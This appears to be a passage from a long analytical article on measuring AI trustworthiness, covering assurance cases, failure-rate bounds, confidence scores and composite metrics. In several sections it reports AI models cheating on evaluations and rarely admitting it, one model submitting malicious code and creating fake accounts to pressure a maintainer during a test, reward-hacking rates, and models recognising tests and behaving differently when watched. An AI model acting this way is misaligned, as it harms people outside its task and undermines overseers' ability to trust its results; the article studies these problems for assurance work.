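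### When nobody knows the right answer

Counting such mistakes requires someone to know which advice was wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have assumed this knowledge even for decisions where it isn't available. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the fog with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The usual measures would count this as well-calibrated trust in a correct recommendation. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone, but the tool assessed none of those options.

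Benk and Sokol also point out that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way. A typical study varies how good the AI is and counts how often people follow it, and researchers may report that count under either name. The overloaded operator who follows advice without believing it would therefore be counted as trusting the AI, and only a separate question about attitude could correct the mistake.

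Benk and Sokol accept that calibration suits problems with known options and a right answer. Identifying a radar track is one such problem, because the track either is a missile or isn't, and investigators can usually find out afterwards. Calibration suits choosing a convoy's route with an AI planner less well, because the officer may still be working out which risks matter and what the alternatives are. Benk and Sokol would judge such a decision by how well people framed it and chose a strategy, but they offer no metric for this. Raees and Papangelis find a similar gap for generative AI, whose outputs often have no single correct version to compare with. Researchers who want a calibration figure for these tools often have to simplify the decision until it has a right answer, and the figure then applies to the simplified decision.

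## Failure rates and safety arguments instead of a trust score

Assurance engineers, who assemble the evidence that authorities use to approve aircraft, reactors and weapons, mostly don't use a trust score. They report how often a system fails in a defined way under stated conditions, how sure they are of that rate, and why it justifies the decision. An officer deciding whether to put a drone into service then has a specific claim to check.

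Tate (2021) argues for this approach in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also produced the TOAST questionnaire. Tate objects to the idea that engineers can "build in" trust, because different people need different evidence before they trust a system. A self-driving car's maker worries about liability, its regulator worries about injuries, and other drivers want to know what the car will do next. A single score would not give all of them the evidence they need.

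Like Razin and Alexander, Tate asks whether a system does its job when people use it correctly and whether its intended users will use it that way. A car that needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom fails the second test. Tate adds that a trustworthy system dependably avoids doing undesirable things. A system is "assured" once the responsible authority has enough justified confidence that it meets these conditions to permit its use in specified contexts.

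### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

An assurance case sets out the reasons for that confidence. Suppose an air-defence unit wants an aid that labels radar tracks. The claim might be that, in the traffic around one base, the aid will label fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. The evidence might be 3,000 recorded flights that it labelled without a mistake. The argument explains why the recordings support the claim. For instance, they might come from the same airspace and cover every type of aircraft that uses it.

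Some doubt remains because the clean record could be luck, and the recordings may not include any aircraft with a faulty transponder, like the Tornado in 2003. Tate deals with doubt by asking how much confidence the authority needs, given the risks and benefits, and how much the evidence justifies. Listing the specific doubts also helps, since each one suggests a further test.

The claim must define failure carefully. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures even when the final answer is right. If an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help, the paper counts that as a success.

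### What a clean test record is worth

Tests often end without a single failure. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

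n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million failure-free trials, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute.

A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of one in a million, has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. Even a system ten times better has only a 74% chance. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

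Even 50 error-free passes by live aircraft before the war would have put an upper bound of 6% on the Patriot's failure rate. In 2003, its crews shot down one friendly flight in 20,000. Ruling out a rate that high would have taken some 60,000 error-free flights.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(dn). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses a language model to search records of test runs for cheating, which includes breaking the rules or going beyond the task. This monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A model with no detected cheating in 475 runs would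 have a bound of 0.6%, or 0.8% if the monitor caught three-quarters of cases. Asking the models whether they cheated would not reliably reveal the missed cases, since they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. US roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12 and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if they were as safe as human drivers, because testers would have to observe nearly a hundred deaths.

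Engineers can learn sooner from events that happen more often. California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
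| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. The rates imply that the four fleets covered about 4.3 million miles in total, less than 2% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At the human death rate, that distance would produce about 0.05 deaths, so a record of no deaths would have provided almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

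Waymo's disengagements varied from month to month about twice as much as independent events would. Its disengagement rate seemed to be falling when the events were treated as independent, but after a correction for the extra variation, the trend could easily have been chance. The same clumping would make the 3/n bound on the failure rate too low.

Disengagements are an imperfect measure of danger. A cautious test driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a hazardous action by the car isn't counted if no one takes over. A drop in disengagements therefore supports a claim about crashes only if the assurance case also explains how the two are connected.

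### Rare failures that cost the most

A failure rate counts every failure equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* gives a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. It also warns that most AI agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

Suppose one agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and each error costs $10, for an average of 10 cents per task. A second agent gets 0.1% wrong, but once in 100,000 tasks it deletes the booking database, which costs $1 million. The second agent fails about a tenth as often, but its failures cost about $10 per task, 100 times as much as the first agent's. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the second agent would probably look better, because testers would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it delete the database.

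A safety claim should therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity. After 300 clean runs, the agent could still delete the database in up to 1% of tasks, which would mean an average loss of up to $10,000 per task. That evidence might be enough to let the agent issue small refunds, but it is too weak to justify letting it delete data.

Counting failures also hides severity in real incidents. In July 2026, AISI tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software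 project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. The overall rate of 21% gives that run the same weight as the mildest of the nine.

Failures can also become more severe while the failure rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

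### A cheating rate for AI agents

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in its "Frontier Hazard Tracker". The tests measure reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

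These figures are easier to interpret than a trust score because they count a particular kind of behaviour. Gray Swan warns that small rates add up, since agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Like an average success rate, the figure doesn't show whether the failures are spread evenly or confined to one kind of task.

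Repeating the same scenarios does not make up for having few of them. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, however often testers ran them, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of situations where it cheats would be about 11%. That bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the model will meet, which they are not, because Gray Swan's tests target situations where cheating is possible. The 0.8% is therefore a rate per opportunity, and an owner needs to know how often opportunities arise to convert it into a rate per task.

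IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, another index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That is the best result on the index, and the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, has 39%. In Gray Swan's tests, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. The two organisations may have tested different versions of Opus 5.5, but the gap between Gray Swan's 4.1% and CheatBench's 11% suggests that the choice of scenarios, or the definition of cheating, matters a great deal.

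### Models that recognise a test

The main objection to relying on failure rates is that they predict failures in real use only if the tests resemble real use. This problem is older than AI agents. Tate cites AI aids for reading medical images that helped doctors find more cancers in controlled experiments, but raised costs in clinics without improving detection. Researchers have attributed this difference to the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

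AI models can also tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them at AISI, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Discrimination ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, though newer models have since replaced it. Li and colleagues prompted the models to look for signs of a test, so the results don't show how often models look for these signs unprompted, or whether they behave differently when they find them.

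*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. Training against covert actions reduced them but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the reduction may have come from models recognising the test.

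Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of runs in use, which is over the limit. They also prove that the differential cannot be calculated from an average score. Over an equal mix of the two settings, a model that misbehaves half the time in both has the same 50% average as one that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other. Even after three million clean test runs showed that a model rarely fails in tests, the assurance case would still need separate grounds for believing that it behaves the same way in use.

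Awareness of being tested can raise failure rates in tests as well as lower them, because a model may do things it believes are simulated that it would not do to real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides a target is simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

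Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the replays, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. Newer models can also behave worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block these attacks, so the rates measure how often the model attempts them without filters. A claim about the released product would also need evidence about the filters.

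### Monitoring, limits and revision

Assurance engineers can reply that pre-release tests are only the first part of the evidence. Field monitoring adds evidence from real use, so engineers don't have to argue that the conditions are realistic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends recording failures together with exposure, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls, so that engineers can calculate failure rates. Public collections of AI incidents usually lack exposure data, so engineers can use them to help identify causes but not to calculate how often failures happen.

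Limits on use are often more effective than further testing. If the refund agent has no permission to delete data, its owner needs evidence only that the permission system works. This is much easier to test than whether the agent deletes the database less than once in 100,000 tasks, which would take 300,000 clean runs to show.

A separate gate that checks the agent's actions can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 300 clean runs show that the agent attempts a harmful action in at most 1% of tasks. In another test, a gate that the agent cannot switch off blocks all 300 harmful actions, which implies that it misses at most 1% of them. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one unblocked harmful action in 10,000 tasks, with at least 90% confidence. Testing the agent and gate together would take more than 20,000 clean runs to support the same claim. The multiplication is valid only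 if the harmful actions used to test the gate resemble those the agent would attempt. An agent that disguises its actions could evade both the gate and the monitor that counts its failures.

The assurance case also needs updating. When the model, its tools or the data it draws on change, earlier evidence may no longer apply, and engineers have to retest whatever the change affects. This makes claims about very rare failures hard to support, because a developer who replaces a model every few months may never accumulate millions of trials on one version.

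Unlike pre-release testing, monitoring detects failures in the field, where they can hurt someone before engineers learn from them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore advises starting with tasks in which a person confirms each result, such as looking up similar past faults, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked reliably in the field.

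## Do scores separate right decisions from wrong ones?

Developers of decision-level scores think operators can use the score on each output to decide which outputs to check. Sceptics reply that most of these scores predict errors no better than the confidence a model already produces. Tests on image classifiers since 2022 have mostly supported the sceptics, but the results for language models and agents are more mixed.

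### Ten decisions and four measures

Here are ten labels from an imaginary radar aid, in order of score. Seven are right.

| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores lie from success rates. Testers first put decisions with similar scores into groups. If a group contains n of the N decisions, with an average score of s and a success rate of a, then

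ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − s|

where the sum runs over the groups. The five highest scores average 0.92, but only 80% of those labels are right. The five lowest average 0.64, and 60% are right. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.08. The figure depends on the grouping, and with each decision in a group of its own it would be 0.34.

The Brier score needs no groups. Let c be the score of one decision, and let y be 1 if that decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

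Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

It comes to 0.19 here, and almost half of that is due to the wrong label with a score of 0.93. Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right decisions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

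AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong decision)

Seven right labels and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The operator mostly cares about a fourth figure, the error rate among the decisions that nobody checks. Someone has to choose a threshold t and accept every decision that scores at least t:

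error rate at t = (wrong decisions scoring t or more) / (all decisions scoring t or more)

At a threshold of 0.70, the operator accepts seven labels, of which one (14%) is wrong. That is about half the 30% error rate among all ten. A stricter threshold of 0.80 raises the error rate to 20%, because it removes two right labels and keeps the wrong one, which has a high score.

If all ten labels instead get a score of 0.70, the aid's average success rate, ECE drops from 0.08 to zero, which means perfect calibration. AUROC drops to 0.5, and any threshold accepts either all ten labels or none. The Brier score rises only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. A vendor who knew the average could assign this score without examining any tracks, and a buyer who compared products on ECE alone would prefer it to the original scores.

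Scores can also be poorly calibrated and still separate right decisions from wrong ones well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes two simulated models that made identical decisions, with the second model's scores squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1. ECE was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, while AUROC was 0.82 for both. The difference in calibration matters when a person reads 0.9 as a 90% chance that the decision is right, or when software multiplies the score by a cost.

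### Elaborate scores against plain confidence

A classifier's plain confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with scores from several research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another. They tested the scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. Their main measure is the error rate among images accepted at a given score threshold, averaged over all thresholds.

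No alternative score beat plain confidence across the whole range of tests. Plain confidence here includes a version that averages 50 runs of the network with random parts switched off. One alternative, ConfidNet, is a second network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. On photos from wildlife cameras, it left an average error rate of 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for plain confidence. On tissue slides, it left 0.5% compared with 1.0%, so a developer who tested it only on the slides would have concluded that it was an improvement.

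Bernhardt and colleagues similarly found that none of nine scores, including the Trust Score of Jiang and colleagues, consistently beat plain confidence on six sets of medical images. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) extended this result to realistic changes in biomedical images, but also found that in three of its four tasks, too many errors went undetected for high-stakes use.

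Researchers disagree about how to compare scores. Jaeger and colleagues want a measure that includes the classifier's accuracy, because some scores require retraining the classifier, and a worse classifier that makes many obvious mistakes can get a misleadingly high AUROC. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC because an accurate classifier leaves few errors among accepted cases even if its score is poor. A measure that includes accuracy suits buyers, who get the classifier and the score together. If the score is added to a finished model, accuracy is the same for every candidate score, so the choice of measure matters much less.

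Adding more signals can make a score worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and compared ways of predicting its errors. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923, and distance from the typical features of the predicted class had 0.822. A standard statistical model that combined these two signals with entropy (how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities) had 0.881. Gogulapati tested only one network on one dataset, and the distance measure was cruder than the Trust Score.

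*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 201 evaluations. Its consistency score measures whether the label stays the same, and how much the confidence shifts, under six mild changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blurring. The table gives the AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones.

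| Test images | Consistency score | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, four networks with a retrained final layer | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Clean, 14 networks built for CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| 19 kinds of corruption, pooled | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Clean images mixed with deliberately altered ones | 0.87 | 0.32 |

On clean images, the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computing as plain confidence and did worse. Kalita and Singh explain that a small change to an image flips the label mainly when the top two classes were nearly tied, which plain confidence already shows. Among images with a similar lead for the top class, how far the network's outputs moved separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515.

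The last row of the table is the important exception because an attacker had altered those images to make the network confident in a wrong class, so high confidence was a sign of error. Random noise also inflates confidence. On noisy images, checking whether a prediction changed after blurring gave an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the top class's lead over the second. But users need to know what kind of disturbance they face. Adding consistency measures to confidence raised AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could also evade it, although only 6% to 9% of such attacks changed the label.

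Averaging the network's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image takes little compute, and it beat plain confidence on clean images, raising AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Averaging also helped in the study by Jaeger and colleagues. It seems to give a better estimate of the same probability, while measures of disagreement mostly repeat information already in the confidence score.

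### Confidence in words and numbers

When users ask a language model how confident it is in its answers, it gives similar numbers for most of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. With so many ties, the AUROC depends on how its formula treats them. The version printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always stated the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

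In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. In every model, stated confidence was also less well calibrated than the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Stated confidence did better in other studies, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better measure can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) combines stated confidence with probabilities. If a model states "95", the method also uses the probabilities the model gave to other digits. This raised AUROC by 0.9 percentage points over stated confidence and by 4.7 over word probabilities.

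Training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for accurate confidence, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few values it used often until they matched its average success rate, much like the constant score of 0.70. To address this, they added an earlier training stage. In this stage, the target confidence for each practice answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model sees each target value equally often, which teaches it to use the whole scale. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination with five training methods.

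Agents have to estimate whether a long series of actions will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* asked agents to judge finished code on 100 programming tasks. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, since superseded, predicted a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the tasks succeeded. Their AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the chance level of 0.5. A standard rescaling cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 but didn't change the ranking, so the rescaled scores were accurate on average but gave very little help in choosing which code to review. Asking several models doesn't fix this either. In 87% of cases, three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

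Newer open models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 was 13 percentage points too confident, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was 38 points too confident. On a harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' confidence fell less than their success rate.

Other results are more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' stated confidence useful for ranking, but too high to read as a probability. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding an agent for confidence that matched the outcome taught it to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not learn to recognise which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An owner could therefore use such a score to pass hard tasks to a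 person, but not to pick the best of several attempts.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* provides the best evidence for looking inside a model. It tested nine combinations of model and environment, and a score based on internal representations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine. Word probabilities were the worst at separating successes from failures. The sceptics' result for image classifiers therefore doesn't carry over to agents, probably because an agent can assign high probability to every word it writes while following a bad plan.

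### Strange inputs and wrong answers

Many trust scores measure how unusual an input is, because models often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. But detecting unusual inputs is a different task from detecting wrong decisions. A model may correctly label brightened photos of trucks even though they look nothing like its training data. A radar classifier may mislabel a descending aircraft that flies like a missile, even when the input closely resembles its training data.

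In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution input and accepts every familiar one, to test how well it would catch a network's errors. They ran it in 54 scenarios, with two kinds of network. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of known classes, and it also rejected many right answers. At one level of added brightness, a network still labelled 80% of images correctly, so rejecting them all would discard about four right answers for every error.

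Real detectors are further from the goal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that they usually test whether an input produces unusual features or low confidence inside the model, not whether it came from a different source. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that such methods did best only when the new images had nothing to do with the task, as when an animal classifier was shown house numbers. The trust metric presented at I/ITSEC was tested with letters and digits, which is close to this easy case.

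A detector of strange inputs is still useful as an alarm about changed conditions, alongside a separate score for individual mistakes.

### When hard cases become common

A threshold can fail even if the score ranks decisions as well as ever. Let e be the aid's overall error rate, r the share of right decisions that the threshold accepts, and w the share of wrong ones. The error rate among accepted decisions is

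w × e / (w × e + r × (1 − e))

If a threshold accepts 95% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, and 5% of all labels are wrong, then 1.1% of accepted labels are wrong. If bad weather raises the overall error rate to 30% and nothing else changes, the error rate among accepted labels rises to 8.3%. AUROC stays the same, so a tester who reported only AUROC would miss the change.

In practice, a threshold set on one subject can be less accurate on another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty scores for language models. They set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers to trivia questions, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. With thresholds set on other trivia questions, most scores missed the target by less than 5 percentage points on average. With thresholds set on arithmetic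 problems, the miss for one score based on the model's internal attention patterns rose from 3 points to 26. Only three of the 19 scores stayed close to their targets throughout. Stated confidence was among the worst, missing by 17 points in one model even when the subject stayed the same.

Sending doubtful cases to a person stops helping much if conditions get bad enough. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested a model that outlines regions of an image pixel by pixel. Under strong noise and blur, the model's overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.76 to 0.19, but the AUROC of its uncertainty score fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. The score still ranked pixels better than chance, but most pixels were wrong, so a reviewer would have had to redo nearly everything.

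The usual remedy is to reset the threshold with fresh labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) treats deployment as a series of regimes and uses a labelled batch from each new one, aiming to keep the error rate below a limit in each. Someone has to notice that the regime has changed and label the cases, and the old threshold stays in force until they do. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones, which can detect a change before any labels arrive.

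### Using a score, and judging a new one

Under stable conditions, even a simple score can save a lot of checking. Gogulapati set a limit of 5% errors among accepted images and used 1,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would meet it with 95% confidence. With entropy as the score, 84.8% of 10,000 new images passed the threshold, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. A reviewer who checked the other 1,518 images would have found about three-quarters of the classifier's 708 errors.

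The other quarter, about 174 errors, had scores good enough to pass. Such a score can help allocate a reviewer's time when a missed error is tolerable. It can't justify firing at a particular track, and it offers little protection against an adversary who tries to make the model confident.

The main burden is labelling enough images. Gogulapati compared 315 possible rules at once, which requires a wider safety margin than testing one. With that margin, a rule had to accept at least 171 labelled images without error to meet the 5% limit. With only 250 labelled images, neither the distance score nor the three-signal combination qualified. A team that fixes one score and one threshold in advance needs only about 60 error-free cases.

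To show that a new score is useful, its developers should compare it with plain confidence on the same finished model, using new labelled cases from the intended operating conditions. They should also use separate test sets for foreseeable changes, such as a new sensor or bad weather. Testers then use each score to select the same number of decisions for review and count the errors in each group. For the I/ITSEC metric, they could compare the 10% of flights with the lowest trust and the 10% with the lowest confidence. The comparison should also include an averaged version of plain confidence and, for agents, a score from internal representations if the buyer can access them.

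Rounding can also make the baseline look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high confidences to exactly 1, so those predictions could no longer be ranked against each other. For one accurate network, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 0.86 to 0.95. A new score with an AUROC of 0.90 would have seemed better than plain confidence only because of the rounding.

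## Can several measures be merged into one number?

A buyer who tests drones for accuracy, robustness, security and ease of use gets four results per drone, so comparing 20 drones means reading 80 results. Many evaluators therefore combine the measures into one number, called a composite score. Critics say a composite score can hide a failure that should have stopped the purchase.

### What a merged score can hide

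There is a good case for merging. The buyer has to pick one drone, and choosing from four scores means weighing them against each other, usually without writing down how. A formula makes the weights explicit, so other people can dispute them, and applies the same weights to every drone. It also allows a simple rule, such as sending back any drone that scores below 70.

Averaging is statistically sound when the measures are repeated readings of the same quantity. If ten questionnaire items measure one attitude, each with an independent error of the same size, the error in their average is about a third of the error in a single item. Security and ease of use are separate qualities, and a drone can be excellent at one and terrible at the other. Averaging them lets a strength make up for a failure, and a developer who knows the formula can work on whichever part raises the average with the least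 effort.

The table shows three invented drones with scores from 0 to 100. The weighted mean gives security 40% and the other parts 20% each. The capped mean can't exceed 30 if security is below 30.

| | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 74 | 95 |
| Robustness | 95 | 74 | 95 |
| Security | 25 | 74 | 70 |
| Ease of use | 95 | 74 | 95 |
| Mean | 77.5 | 74 | 88.8 |
| Weighted mean | 67 | 74 | 85 |
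| Minimum | 25 | 74 | 70 |
| Capped mean | 30 | 74 | 88.8 |

The plain mean puts A ahead of B, although an attacker might easily take control of A. A weighted mean keeps A ahead if security counts for less than 30% of the score and puts B ahead if it counts for more, but no test of the drones can show whether 25% or 35% is the right weight. The minimum needs no weights, but it puts B ahead of C because of a four-point difference on security and ignores C's 21-point lead on everything else. The capped mean reflects A's security problem, but someone who sees only the score of 30 can't tell whether A is otherwise excellent or bad at everything.

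A partial ordering ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every part and better on at least one. That puts C above A and leaves B unranked against both. This method also avoids weights, but it ignores how large the differences are and often gives no answer. For example, if two systems are compared on ten parts and a coin toss decides the winner of each, one system will win all ten only about 0.2% of the time.

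Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make a philosophical case against letting one quality compensate for another. They ask when a person has adequate grounds for relying on a generative AI output. Besides accuracy, they require that the system communicate its limits, let users inspect and challenge the basis of an output, and not discount what people know because of who they are. They call these conditions "non-fungible", meaning that a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another.

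One of Karnatak and colleagues' cases is an audit of three models that rank résumés. Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of racial comparisons. Adding a clear warning about this bias and tools for inspecting the ranking would raise an average of the three conditions, but the ranking would be just as biased. Karnatak and colleagues therefore want evaluators to set a threshold for each condition, suited to the context, and report which thresholds a system misses, instead of asking whether it is trustworthy "overall".

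This is convincing for requirements that a system has to meet, and Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their reliability average for a similar reason. It is less useful for choosing between two systems that both pass, where trading a little speed for a little accuracy may be reasonable. Karnatak and colleagues also don't supply thresholds, and choosing them takes as much judgment as choosing weights. Requiring a system to pass every test also makes it more likely that measurement errors will cause an adequate system to fail. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

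### Measurement trees and the NIST pilot

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) at NIST propose a "measurement tree" to keep the total and its parts together. The leaves are individual data points, such as one person's answer to one question. Each higher node summarises the nodes directly below it with a rule the designers choose, such as the mean or the maximum. The root at the top holds the total.

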